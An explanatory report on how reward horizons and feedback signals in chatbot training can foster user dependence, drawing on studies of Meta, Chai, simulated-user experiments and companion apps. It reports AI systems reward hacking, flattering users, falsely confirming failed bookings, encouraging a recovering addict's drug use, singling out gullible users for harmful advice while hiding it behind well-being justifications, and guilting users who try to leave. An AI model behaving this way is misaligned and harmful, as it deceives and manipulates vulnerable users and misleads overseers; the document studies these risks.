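# Short-horizon and approval-based training as a guard against user dependence on AI chatbots

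## How training credit works and what dependence means

Short-horizon training gives each of an AI system's actions credit only for its immediate result. Approval-based training adds an overseer, either a person or another AI system, who judges how useful the action looks for the future. Researchers proposed combining the two to guard against AI systems learning long, opaque strategies for scoring well. The combination may also protect chatbot users from becoming dependent. A company that trains its chatbot on whether people come back can end up with one that people find hard to leave, even if nobody at the company wanted that.

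*Are you the customer, or the product?*, a blog post from the AI safety nonprofit LawZero, lists ordinary training signals: a thumbs up or down, whether the user continued the conversation, and whether the user came back the next day. A thumbs up arrives within seconds of a reply, while a return visit may come a day or a month later. The designers of the training decide how much to credit the earlier reply for the return visit, and that decision changes which replies the chatbot learns to give.

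### Reinforcement learning for a chatbot

Companies build a chatbot by first training a large language model to predict text and then adjusting it so that its answers suit the people who will use it. Much of the adjusting is reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives a number called a reward for each, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned high rewards. The system's rule for choosing actions is called its policy. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the third chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, defines a policy as a mapping from situations to the probabilities of the possible actions. For a chatbot, the situation is the conversation so far, the action is a reply, and the policy is the language model itself, which determines how likely each reply is.

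A step is the unit of behaviour that receives one reward. It can be a single reply or a whole conversation. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, combines short-horizon training with an overseer's approval. In that paper, a step ends when the system receives a reward or an outside response that could affect what it does next.

People cannot rate every reply that a training run produces, so developers collect a smaller set of human judgements and train a second model, called the reward model, to predict them. The reward model then scores replies during training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) reports that the developers of InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training method ChatGPT followed, used about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning. Because the reward model learns to predict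 the raters' judgements, its scores will favour flattery if the raters do.

Most systems act more than once, and an action can affect rewards that come later. The standard way to add those rewards up is the discounted return (the word "return" has nothing to do with a user's return visit):

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

R₁ is the reward for the current step, R₂ the reward for the next one, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, the current action receives credit for 90 percent of the next step's reward and 81 percent of the one after that. With γ at 0, every term after the first vanishes and G equals R₁. Sutton and Barto call such a learner "myopic" and warn that maximizing immediate reward can reduce access to future rewards. A designer who worries about dependence wants a chatbot close to this, one that gets no reward for securing the user's next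 visit.

The horizon is the number of later steps that count. Technical papers usually include the current step, so a horizon of 1 in their notation means that no later step counts. Farquhar and colleagues treat a horizon of 1 as equivalent to a discount of 0. Under either setting, the best action is the one with the highest immediate reward.

In the usual set-up for training chatbots, as Lambert explains, one prompt and one reply make up a complete episode, and the next prompt comes from a dataset instead of from the user's reaction. Descriptions of this training often mention a discount factor of 1, or "no discounting". That factor applies only to the tokens (word fragments) within a single reply, so that all of them share equally in the reply's rating. If the user returns next week, that visit falls outside the episode and the reply gets no credit for it. Training on ratings of single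 replies is therefore already short-horizon with respect to return visits. That changes if the developer extends the episode to a whole conversation or a user's whole history with the product, or includes later behaviour in the score of each reply.

### Retention and dependence

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) reports work on Chai, a chatbot app whose characters act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. It defines day-X retention as the fraction of users who engage with the chatbot on the Xth day after their first conversation. Companies typically target day-30 retention, which is slow and expensive to measure because the same users have to keep talking to the same version of the chatbot for the whole month. The paper nonetheless describes retention as the overall figure that commercial operators often try to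 raise, on the assumption that people who find the replies captivating will come back more.

Dependence is reliance on a chatbot that the user finds hard to reduce and that harms the user's life or abilities. People can use a chatbot often without being dependent on it. An accountant who asks one about spreadsheet formulas every working day would be annoyed to lose it, but could go back to a manual and has given up nothing important. Someone who can't settle an argument with their partner without first consulting a chatbot, and has stopped trying to, is dependent even if they use it only three times a week.

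In *Who's in Charge?*, a study of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) grade "reliance and dependency" on four levels. At the lowest level, the chatbot is one tool among many, and the user functions normally without it. At the mild level, the user checks it habitually or feels uncomfortable without access. At the moderate level, the user becomes distressed and has difficulty functioning when it is unavailable, and at the severe level, the user cannot get through the day without it. None of these descriptions includes hours of use or number of messages.

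Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, draw a similar distinction for emotional support. In their view, turning to an AI companion for comfort is not a problem in itself but becomes overreliance when it grows compulsive, crowds out other people or reduces the user's autonomy. They assess harm separately. In 114 conversations donated by adult users of Character.AI and Replika, they found behaviours relevant to overreliance in 63.2 percent and observable relational harm in 10.5 percent. The definition of dependence above requires both the behaviour and the harm, so it is stricter than their notion of overreliance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes emotional dependence in more clinical terms, as intense need and craving, an unhealthy pattern of submission, self-deception and persistent negative feelings.

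People may return to a chatbot because it is useful or because they have become dependent on it. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) treats return visits as a sign of usefulness, and says the company pays attention to whether people come back daily, weekly or monthly. The same post says that less time in the product is often a sign of success, so OpenAI does not count every form of engagement as good. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants Claude to behave, considers both explanations. It says that people return to a trusted friend because the friend brings real value to their lives, not because they feel a compulsion. It considers reliance acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for a piece of code, for instance, may not want to learn how to write it.

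A log of visits shows that an account was active on day 30, but not why the user came back or what they think of their use on reflection.

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) formally models this ambiguity in online media. It starts with a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping somebody will take it away. In the model, each user consists of two decision-makers. The impulsive one continues to the next item whenever the current item appeals to it. The reflective one weighs the value of staying against that of doing something else, but decides only when the impulsive one doesn't choose to continue. The model measures the user's welfare by the reflective one's preferences.

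If the reflective self made every choice, longer sessions would mean happier users, and a platform could safely maximize session length. Once impulse controls some of the choices, a platform can lengthen sessions by offering either more valuable content or content that is harder to put down, and session length doesn't distinguish between the two. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform aims only to make its users happy, so the error comes from inferring preferences from behaviour and would remain under a different business model.

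Their model offers one reason to prefer retention to session length as a measure. The reflective self also decides whether to visit the platform at all, and stays away once it expects a visit to bring more loss than benefit. This is why some users in the model spend more and more time on a platform and then abruptly quit. If chatbot users behaved like that, a return visit would be decent evidence of value, since the reflective self would have approved it. But a person who opens the app out of compulsion hasn't approved the visit in this way. Retention is therefore a misleading measure for the users a safeguard is meant to protect, and is most reliable for those least at risk.

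### A worked example

Suppose a company trains a chatbot by treating each session as one step and using the user's rating of the session, between 0 and 1, as the reward. The chatbot could settle into either of two styles.

The "finish" style answers the question and lets the user go. Users rate its sessions 0.9 on average and come back after each one with probability 0.5. The "hook" style leaves something unresolved and gives the user a reason to come back tomorrow. Users rate its sessions slightly lower, at 0.8, but come back with probability 0.8. These numbers are invented for illustration.

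LawZero gives two example replies to show what the styles might look like. The user plans to quit their job and trade shares full time after three profitable months. In the finishing reply, the chatbot explains that three months are too few to tell skill from luck, and asks about the worst losses, the returns after taxes and fees, and the user's savings. In the hooking reply, it calls the streak exciting, asks what the user's gut says about the risk, promises to be there day or night, and proposes a daily check-in. Both replies end with a question, so a rule against closing questions would not distinguish them.

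To compare the styles, assume that the chatbot behaves the same way at every session and that a user who fails to come back is gone for good. Write r for the rating, p for the probability of a return visit, and V for the value of a style, meaning its expected discounted return from the start of a session. The session itself earns r. With probability p the user comes back, and then the situation is exactly what it was before, worth V again but discounted by γ. With probability 1 − p there is nothing more to earn. So

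V = r + γpV,

and solving for V gives

V = r / (1 − γp).

The first line applies a recursion in Sutton and Barto, by which the return at one step equals the next reward plus γ times the return from the step after. One can also reach the result by adding up the sessions one by one, r + γpr + (γp)²r and so on, which is a geometric series with the same sum. Putting in the numbers for the two styles gives these values:

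| Discount γ | Finish: 0.9 / (1 − 0.5γ) | Hook: 0.8 / (1 − 0.8γ) | Higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.80 | Finish |
| 0.3125 | 1.07 | 1.07 | Tie |
| 0.5 | 1.20 | 1.33 | Hook |
| 0.9 | 1.64 | 2.86 | Hook |

When the discount factor γ is 0, only the rating matters, and finishing scores higher than the hook, 0.9 to 0.8. The two tie when 0.9 × (1 − 0.8γ) = 0.8 × (1 − 0.5γ), which reduces to 0.1 = 0.32γ, or γ = 0.3125. Above that point the hook scores higher, and at γ = 0.9 it leads by 2.86 to 1.64.

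A discount of 0.3125 is low, since it counts the next session at less than a third of its rating and the one after at less than a tenth. The threshold also depends on how much lower users rate the hook. If they rated it 0.89 instead of 0.8, the threshold would fall to about 0.04, and nearly any weight on later sessions would favour hooking.

Hooking can earn more than finishing even over a short horizon. If training counts just one later session, without discounting it, finishing earns 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 1.35 and hooking earns 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1.44. Shortening the horizon from fifty sessions to one therefore doesn't solve the problem, at least with these numbers. If the chatbot could change its style between the two sessions, it would earn even more by hooking in the first and finishing in the second, for 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.52. Hooking is the better choice in every session except the last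 one that counts.

The hook's only advantage is that it leads to more sessions. Users of the hooking chatbot average five sessions, each a bit worse than it could have been, while users of the finishing chatbot average two. After the first session, about 41 percent of the hooking chatbot's users come back at least four more times, compared with about 6 percent of the finishing chatbot's users. On a company's retention chart, the hooking chatbot would look like a much better product.

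It might even be the better product. A return probability of 0.8 isn't necessarily harmful. A demanding language tutor could have the same middling rating because the lessons are hard, and the same high return probability because the students are making progress. Training with a discount of 0 would remove the tutor's approach along with the hook. The example shows that credit for later sessions rewards whatever brings people back, but neither r nor p measures whether those people are dependent.

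Designers of recommendation systems faced the same trade-off before chatbot developers did. *Returning is Believing* (2017) presents an algorithm that weighs the immediate click on a news item against the clicks expected from the user's later visits, and reports tests of it on a log of recommendations from Yahoo's front page. It also includes a proof that if a recommender ignores when users return, its shortfall in total clicks, compared with the best possible strategy, grows in proportion to time. A company that earns its money from clicks or subscriptions has a commercial reason to lengthen the horizon, whatever it believes about its users' welfare.

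### When the hook is flattery

So far, the short horizon has worked because users notice that the hook is slightly worse and rate it lower. Suppose instead that the hook is flattery and they don't notice that it is worse. Another of LawZero's replies to the would-be trader is like this, telling the user they have a real edge and should go for it. Users enjoy hearing this, so they rate the session 0.9 and return with probability 0.8. They rate the sober answer about sample size and savings 0.8 and return with probability 0.5.

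At a discount of 0, the scores are again 0.9 and 0.8, but this time flattery has the higher one. At a discount of 0.9, flattery leads by 3.21 to 1.45. It also leads at every discount in between, because it has both the better rating and the higher return probability. Shortening the horizon shrinks flattery's lead, from more than double the other score to one eighth above it, but training still favours flattery.

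A short horizon removes the reward for bringing users back, but does nothing about replies that users overrate on the spot. Both problems are forms of what Farquhar and colleagues call reward hacking, behaviour that earns a high reward in a way the designer would not have wanted. It is multi-step when the reward depends on several steps together, none of which would have been enough alone. The dangling thread is multi-step because a slightly worse session increases the reward only through the sessions that follow it. Flattery is single-step reward hacking, one undesired action that scores well by itself. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method cannot fix sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear, and that developers need other tools for it.

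This kind of overrating happens in practice. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave thumbs-up at above-average rates to conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, values or actions. In the swapped example, flattery also brings people back, even though training never rewarded their return. A chatbot whose training gave no credit for return visits could therefore still have high retention and dependent users.

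### Why none of this requires intent

A chatbot can learn to "hook" or flatter users without representing their next visit or wanting it to happen, although those words suggest a scheme. A language model gives some probability to many replies to the same prompt, so its replies vary, and a few will happen to end with something unresolved. If the sessions containing those replies receive more total credit than the others, the training algorithm makes similar replies more likely. Over many thousands of conversations, leaving something unresolved becomes the model's normal way to end a reply.

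Farquhar and colleagues attribute an ordinary agent's "planning" to the training process itself, which approximately solves the problem of getting the most total reward over the whole sequence and leaves the agent with the resulting habits. An auditor who searches a chatbot's written reasoning for a plan to retain users may therefore find none, even if the chatbot retains them very effectively.

The company need not intend it either. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, a company tries only to make its users happy, but harms them because it wrongly assumes that what they do shows what they want. LawZero points to cost as another cause. Users' reactions are cheap to collect, while checking whether an answer was true or helped the user is slow and expensive, so training ends up relying on the reactions.

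A model can learn to end conversations with cliffhangers and promises to talk tomorrow from human writing, without any plan, and can keep doing so when training doesn't reward it. Farquhar and colleagues note that systems trained myopically may still show longer-term behavior, much as a model trained to predict one word at a time writes coherent paragraphs. Setting the discount to 0 removes the credit for such endings but adds no penalty for them. In the first version of the example, the penalty came from the users, who rated the hook a tenth of a point lower. If they had rated the two styles the same, training at a discount of 0 would not have favored either.

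## What single-turn ratings select

The worked example used invented ratings, but Meta has trained a chatbot on real ones. Meta AI users can press and hold on a reply to leave a heart. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company turned those hearts into a reward and compared three versions of the model on live users.

### How Meta chose the heart

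Han and colleagues wanted a reaction that was common enough to learn from, easy to read as positive or negative, and correlated with long-term satisfaction. They measured long-term satisfaction by retention, meaning whether new users were active again between days 8 and 14. They used logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome from several measurements, to relate what users did on their first day to retention. They controlled for factors including how many prompts each user sent on the first day and how often they generated images.

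The odds of retention are the probability that a user comes back divided by the probability that they don't. These odds were 1.08 times as high when the share of replies a user hearted was ten percentage points higher. They were 1.05 times as high for the same increase in thumbs-up, and 0.93 times as high for thumbs-down. Meta picked hearts partly because they had the strongest positive link with retention.

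The link is weak, though. If 30 percent of users would return anyway, an odds ratio of 1.08 raises that to about 31.6 percent, and ten percentage points is a huge difference for a reaction that only about 0.1 percent of messages receive. The regression also compares different people, so lovable replies may bring users back, or people who already like the product may both leave more hearts and return more often. Meta used retention to help choose the reward but did not use it as the reward.

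### From hearts to a trained model

To build the reward model, Meta collected a million examples from live traffic. Each contained a reply, up to ten earlier turns of the conversation, and a label showing whether the user left a heart. Hearts are rare, so the researchers oversampled them to make up a tenth of the data. The reward model, a modified 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, learned to estimate the probability that a reply would get a heart. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average scores had a 0.95 correlation with the observed changes in how often users left hearts. But it was poor at telling accurate replies from inaccurate ones, and it sometimes penalized appropriate refusals because people seldom heart a refusal.

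Meta then trained a larger Llama 3, with 70 billion parameters, for helpfulness, safety and expected hearts at once. Each objective had its own reward model and set of prompts. The chatbot wrote four replies to each prompt, and training moved it towards the highest-scoring one. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in every version. The weight on hearts was 0 in the baseline, 0.1 in a "moderate" version and 0.3 in an "aggressive" one. The heart reward scored each reply without counting anything after it, so the chatbot could not increase its reward by keeping a conversation going.

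For the live test, Meta assigned users to the three versions at random, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts per million replies | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

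The gains are small in absolute terms, at 97 extra hearts per million replies for the moderate version and 280 for the aggressive one. The 95 percent confidence interval for the moderate version runs from about 7 to 187 extra hearts. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though Meta assigned users, not individual prompts, to each version. The aggressive version's gain is much more certain. The helpfulness scores come from a reward model that Meta trained on annotators' judgements. Han and colleagues attribute the fall in these scores to training effort going toward hearts instead of helpfulness.

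### Warmer replies and earlier goodbyes

The most visible change was in tone. The two heart-trained versions were more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their replies hardly changed in length. They asked about half as many follow-up questions, such as offering further help at the end of a reply, and said "bye" more often. In one example, a user greets the chatbot and it replies that it was nice chatting and wishes them a wonderful day. In another, a user types gibberish several times in a row and the aggressive version keeps saying goodbye.

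The chatbot learned to say goodbye whether or not the user had finished, because its reward model had learned to associate "bye" with heart reactions. People often leave a heart on the last message of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have one. Han and colleagues count the chatbot's farewells as reward hacking.

A chatbot trained for retention would have no reason to behave like this. The "hook" style in the earlier example is rewarded for leaving something open, whereas Meta's chatbot learned to end conversations, sometimes when they had barely begun. Because replies got no credit for later turns, asking a follow-up question meant losing the chance of a farewell heart for no reward. But the behaviour that training favours depends on the signal as well as the horizon. If Meta had rewarded each reply for getting the user to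 send another message, as Chai's reward model did, training would probably have favoured questions over farewells.

The word "bye" probably accounts for little of the gain in hearts. The aggressive version used it in about 20,800 more replies per million than the baseline. If each of those replies had twice the usual chance of a heart, they would add roughly 21 of the 280 hearts gained per million. Most of the rest presumably came from warmth. Hearts rose most in role-playing, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship, which fits that explanation.

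The stakes for users are also high in these conversations. Sharma and colleagues classified Claude conversations by their potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions. That potential was moderate or severe in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, the highest rate of any topic, and in less than 1 percent of those about software development.

The one-reply reward therefore weakened one retention tactic and strengthened warmth, which may itself bring people back. Han and colleagues list hearts, helpfulness, safety violations and refusals for the three versions, but not whether users of the warmer versions returned more often. The earlier regression suggests that the hearts themselves would have very little effect on retention. Even if hearts caused retention at the rate the odds ratio implies, an increase of 0.028 percentage points would raise the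 odds of return by only about 0.02 percent. Warmth could still have a larger effect on the many users who never leave hearts.

### Simulated users who reward harm

Meta's users mostly rewarded a pleasant tone. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) studied what happens when users reward something harmful. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot with safety training, and had other language models play its users and rate its replies from 1 to 10. They treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the chatbot on both, then repeated the cycle with the updated chatbot.

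They built four settings:

- In the therapy setting, users described a temptation such as drinking or theft and gave high ratings to replies that supported it.
- In the political setting, users rewarded agreement with their views.
- In the booking setting, the booking tool always failed, but users could not see the failure.
- In the advice setting, users were unsure about doing something risky. If they did it they enjoyed it, and they tended to rate the rest of the conversation more highly.

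Training made harmful behaviour common in all four settings within a few rounds. The chatbot told a chef who had once overdosed on heroin that a small hit before a food critic's visit was a great idea. It also confirmed restaurant bookings that had failed. Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, developed similar problems.

Conversations lasted one turn in the therapy and political settings and two in the others, and training did not assign credit to any turns before those. The therapy and political results are therefore examples of purely single-step reward hacking, which a discount factor of 0 would not have prevented.

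In the advice setting, by contrast, part of the reward for urging the user on came from the second rating, after the user had acted. A horizon of one reply would remove that part but leave any reward the user gave the first reply for being encouraging.

In their preprint, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) report that exploratory runs with horizons of up to ten steps produced no significant increase in harm over runs with one or two. They attribute this to unstable training and expect manipulation to become more effective as long-horizon methods improve, so the result is weak evidence that long horizons are safe.

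### Targeting the susceptible

At first, every simulated user was open to manipulation. The researchers then mixed two groups in the therapy setting. "Gameable" users, whose profiles described them as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, rewarded harmful encouragement, while the others rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and to treat nearly everyone else properly. The researchers showed the chatbot the same man with an anger problem twice, changing only his profile. It praised the "independent" version for facing the harm he was causing and told the "gullible" version that his wife should be more submissive.

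The profiles might have made gameable users too easy to identify, so the researchers tried other cues, with half of the users gameable. In one run the groups differed only in their favourite colour, and the chatbot learned the harmful behaviour even faster. In another, both groups began with identical profiles and messages, so the chatbot could tell them apart only by their later messages. Williams and colleagues report that it behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with gameable users and 20 percent with the rest. Making the groups harder to distinguish reduced the targeting, but it also exposed users who would have rewarded honest advice to the harmful behaviour.

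If real ratings work like this, people who already depend on a chatbot could get its worst advice, while average satisfaction scores look fine.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They mixed standard safety-training data into each round, up to 75 percent of the total, but much of the harmful behaviour remained. They also had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but none of the four filter versions worked well in every setting. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead. It told one person who was considering a film festival pass that subtitles can be tiring. The filter often failed to flag such nudges.

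Standard tests would have missed much of this. The chatbot trained with 2 percent gameable users scored about the same as the original on two sycophancy tests and a toxicity test. A therapy chatbot trained with extra safety data had a lower toxicity score than the original (0.04 versus 0.12) but still encouraged users' harmful plans. Reading the chatbot's written reasoning was little help in spotting the problem, because the chatbot almost always justified harmful replies by citing the user's well-being.

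The researchers acknowledge that parts of the set-up are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that keeps failing. They also wrote the prompts that determined how gameable users would rate replies. The experiments therefore show what training can do with such users, but not how many of them exist.

### How people rate flattery

Experiments with real people suggest that a taste for flattery is widespread. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 participants. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The chatbot was instructed to treat the participant's behaviour as justified in one version and unjustified in the other.

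People who talked to the flattering version were about 25 percent more convinced that they had been in the right, and about 10 percent less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. In the preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that participants still rated the quality of its replies 9 percent higher, trusted it more, and were 13 percent more willing to use it again for similar questions. Flattery also had an advantage in both ratings and return visits in the second version of the worked example.

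The size of the effect should be interpreted with some caution. The other chatbot was instructed to find fault, so the experiment doesn't show how flattery would compare with a balanced reply. Participants also reported, after a single conversation, whether they intended to use the chatbot again, which is not the same as depending on it, despite the paper's title.

Cheng and colleagues found that, across eleven models from several companies, AI affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. The GPT-4o version they tested predates the April 2025 update that drew public complaints about sycophancy, so the flattery is not limited to that release.

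Users can't rate a reply lower for flattery they don't recognize. Cheng and colleagues found that participants mentioned objectivity about as often when describing the flattering chatbot as when describing the critical one. In another experiment, they told some participants that a reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. Flattery swayed both groups' judgements of the conflict to a similar degree.

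Some users notice flattery and dislike it. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, analysed 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a ChatGPT forum on Reddit. Many posters found the constant praise irritating, and some deliberately gave the chatbot bad ideas to see whether it would object. Others, often people dealing with trauma, mental health problems or isolation, sought affirmation. About 1.4 percent of the discussion concerned addiction, but this is a rough estimate from keyword counts, and the forum's members may not be typical users.

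If the irritated users give flattering replies lower ratings and the isolated users give them higher ones, a chatbot that can tell the two groups apart gets the highest ratings by flattering only the isolated users, much as the simulated therapist learned to do.

### Harm that users have not noticed

In ordinary use, people rate some kinds of harmful conversation below average, but not others. Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, looking for both the potential for distortion and signs that it had actually happened. Conversations in which users had adopted a false belief got a thumbs up more often than average. Those in which users had acted against their own values or accepted a moral judgement that wasn't really theirs got one much less often than average.

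Users often express regret in conversations of the second kind, for instance after sending a message that Claude drafted and then feeling it wasn't them. These users had discovered the harm by the time they rated the conversation, but a user who still believes something false has no reason to give a thumbs-down.

The ratings cover whole conversations, come only from users who chose to give them, and don't show how those users would have rated a different reply. The comparison covers distorted beliefs, value judgements and actions, but doesn't separately test conversations with signs of dependence. Of the kinds of potential distortion that users rated above average, the closest to dependence is distorted action, in which people hand personal decisions to the chatbot or have it script their messages.

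Ratings can also mislead without any flattery. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, had small language models attempt tasks each day and trained them each night on the attempts that simulated users seemed happy with. On a customer-service benchmark, the customers could read the conversation but not see whether the agent had completed the task. The system classified their reactions correctly, yet 80 percent of the attempts it trained on were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent.

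On a shopping benchmark where users knew the outcome, one version of the system mistook polite resignation for approval, and three of its five runs collapsed. The next version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of its five runs stayed close to the results of training on true outcomes, though performance later declined. Careful reading of users' replies can correct for politeness but can't supply information the users never had.

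Dependence is especially hard for users to reflect in their ratings. Someone who asks a chatbot to write an apology can judge the apology at once. But if they gradually lose the ability to write one themselves, they may not notice for months, so they can't take that loss into account when they rate the reply.

Instead of training on raw ratings, developers can use a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Sharma and colleagues tested one on 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, such as a direct verdict on a decision the user should make. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each prompt, and the researchers used the reward model to select the highest-scoring reply from progressively larger sets. The share of disempowering replies among those selected did not change substantially as the sets grew, which suggests that the reward model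 neither favoured nor penalised them much. Training on it would probably not make such replies much more common, but it would do little to discourage them in a chatbot that already gave them.

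## What retention metrics select

Meta checked its choice of reaction against retention, but trained its chatbot only on heart reactions. Chai aimed to increase retention itself. In 2023, Irvine and colleagues built a reward from what Chai's users did after each reply, then judged the results by how many people were still using the app a month later. Their models were very small by today's standards, but few companies have described this method so openly.

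### How Chai turned behaviour into a reward

A visit on day 30 is weak evidence about any one reply, since the user may have read hundreds of others in between. Chai therefore used a substitute from its logs, labelling a reply as engaging if the user sent at least K more messages after it. In a conversation with ten replies, all but the last two count as engaging if K is 2, and all but the last if K is 1.

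The logs contained two other labels. One was whether a user pressed the button to regenerate a reply, which suggests that they disliked it. The other was a rating from one to four stars, which the app requested for about 5 percent of replies. The ratings carried less information because 84 percent of them were four stars. Reward models trained on them lengthened conversations by at most 10 percent.

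Chai trained a small reward model to predict these labels from the latest part of a conversation. It then used best-of-N selection, without retraining the chatbot. In this method, the chatbot writes several candidate replies, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. Selection can only favour replies that the chatbot would sometimes have written anyway, but it still changes what users see. Chai normally used four candidates. When it tried 16, conversations grew by a further 14 percent, though the extra candidates required more computing.

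In the main test, new users talked for thirty days to a chatbot that had either no reward model or one of three. The table shows the changes relative to the chatbot with no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not regenerate the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

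The retention figures are relative increases, with margins of error of about 4.5 percentage points either way. If 10 percent of users would have been active on day 30 anyway, the best reward model would raise that to about 13 percent. In the test where retention rose by more than 30 percent, conversations were only 16.8 percent longer. Irvine and colleagues advertise that rise alongside conversations up to 70 percent longer, as if the longer conversations had produced it.

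The label that recorded whether users kept talking lengthened conversations the most but raised retention the least. Avoiding replies that users would reject barely lengthened conversations but raised retention about twice as much. Long sessions and return visits are therefore different targets, and a company that trains for one may get little of the other.

### Why a fast label can still prolong the chat

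When K is 1, the label is known as soon as the user replies or leaves, which takes about as long as giving a heart. This is about as short-horizon as feedback from a live user can be.

Yet this reward counts the last reply of every conversation as a failure, even when the user left because they had what they came for. It clearly favours replies that end with a question, whereas Meta's heart reactions, an equally fast signal, favoured goodbyes.

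Chai also tried larger values of K, which make the label slower and more demanding. Setting K to 2 lengthened conversations more than setting it to 1, but raising it to 4 or 8 brought no further gain. Labels based on only the user's next one or two messages were therefore enough to create nearly all the pressure to prolong the chat.

The "finish" and "hook" styles from the earlier example show the same thing for whole sessions. With a discount of 0 and ratings as the reward, finishing earned 0.9 and hooking 0.8. If the company keeps the discount at 0 but rewards each session according to whether the user comes back, the expected rewards are the return probabilities, 0.5 for finishing and 0.8 for hooking, so training favors hooking. A discount of 0 can't prevent this if the designer includes the return visit in the current reward.

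### What companies say they measure

Chai continued to use retention to compare chatbots. In *Blending Is All You Need*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024) call retention a standard industry measure but make time spent per visitor their main objective because, they argue, good conversations hold people for longer. They tested a "blended" chatbot that picks one of three small models at random to write each reply. On day 20, the blended chatbot beat OpenAI's much larger GPT-3.5 on both retention and time spent per visitor.

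One of the three small models, Vicuna, started with lower retention than the blend but lost its users more slowly. A company that measured retention for a week might therefore choose a different chatbot than if it had measured for several months.

OpenAI said in August 2025 that it cared more about whether people left having done what they came for than about time spent or clicks. Companion apps have a more direct interest in long sessions. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined six of them. Three, PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai, showed advertisements, and all but Flourish sold premium extras. Flourish is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, a company whose legal purpose includes a social good.

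### What happens when users say goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues studied the moment when a user tries to leave. People often say goodbye to a chatbot, as they would to a person. In logs from three chatbots, 11 to 23 percent of conversations contained a farewell, and the share rose above half among some of the longest ones. An app can easily detect a farewell and respond to it.

The researchers had GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four messages with a companion and then said goodbye, 200 times on each app. Across the apps other than Flourish, 37 percent of the replies to the goodbye used guilt, pressure, curiosity or pretended force to try to keep the user from leaving. The rate was 59 percent on PolyBuzz, 57 on Talkie, 31 on Replika, 26.5 on Character.ai, 13.5 on Chai and zero on Flourish.

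De Freitas and colleagues leave the cause open, and the audit can't show that training on engagement is to blame. Chai, the only one of the five companies whose engagement training is described above, had the lowest rate, although its models may have changed a great deal since 2023. The lines could also come from a developer's instructions, from the characters that users design, or from the romantic fiction in a model's training data.

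They then tested whether the lines work. In one experiment, 1,161 adults talked for 15 minutes with an AI companion called Jessie, picked a farewell from a list and received one of six replies. They could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. A separate group of 1,137 people read a short exchange on a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

| Jessie's answer to the goodbye | Further messages | Further seconds | Intention to quit (0–100) |
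|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Has one more thing to say before the user goes | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Says it exists only for the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

All five manipulative answers kept people longer than the neutral one, and the curiosity hook kept them by far the longest. It worked equally well after five and fifteen minutes of conversation, so it doesn't depend on users having bonded with the chatbot.

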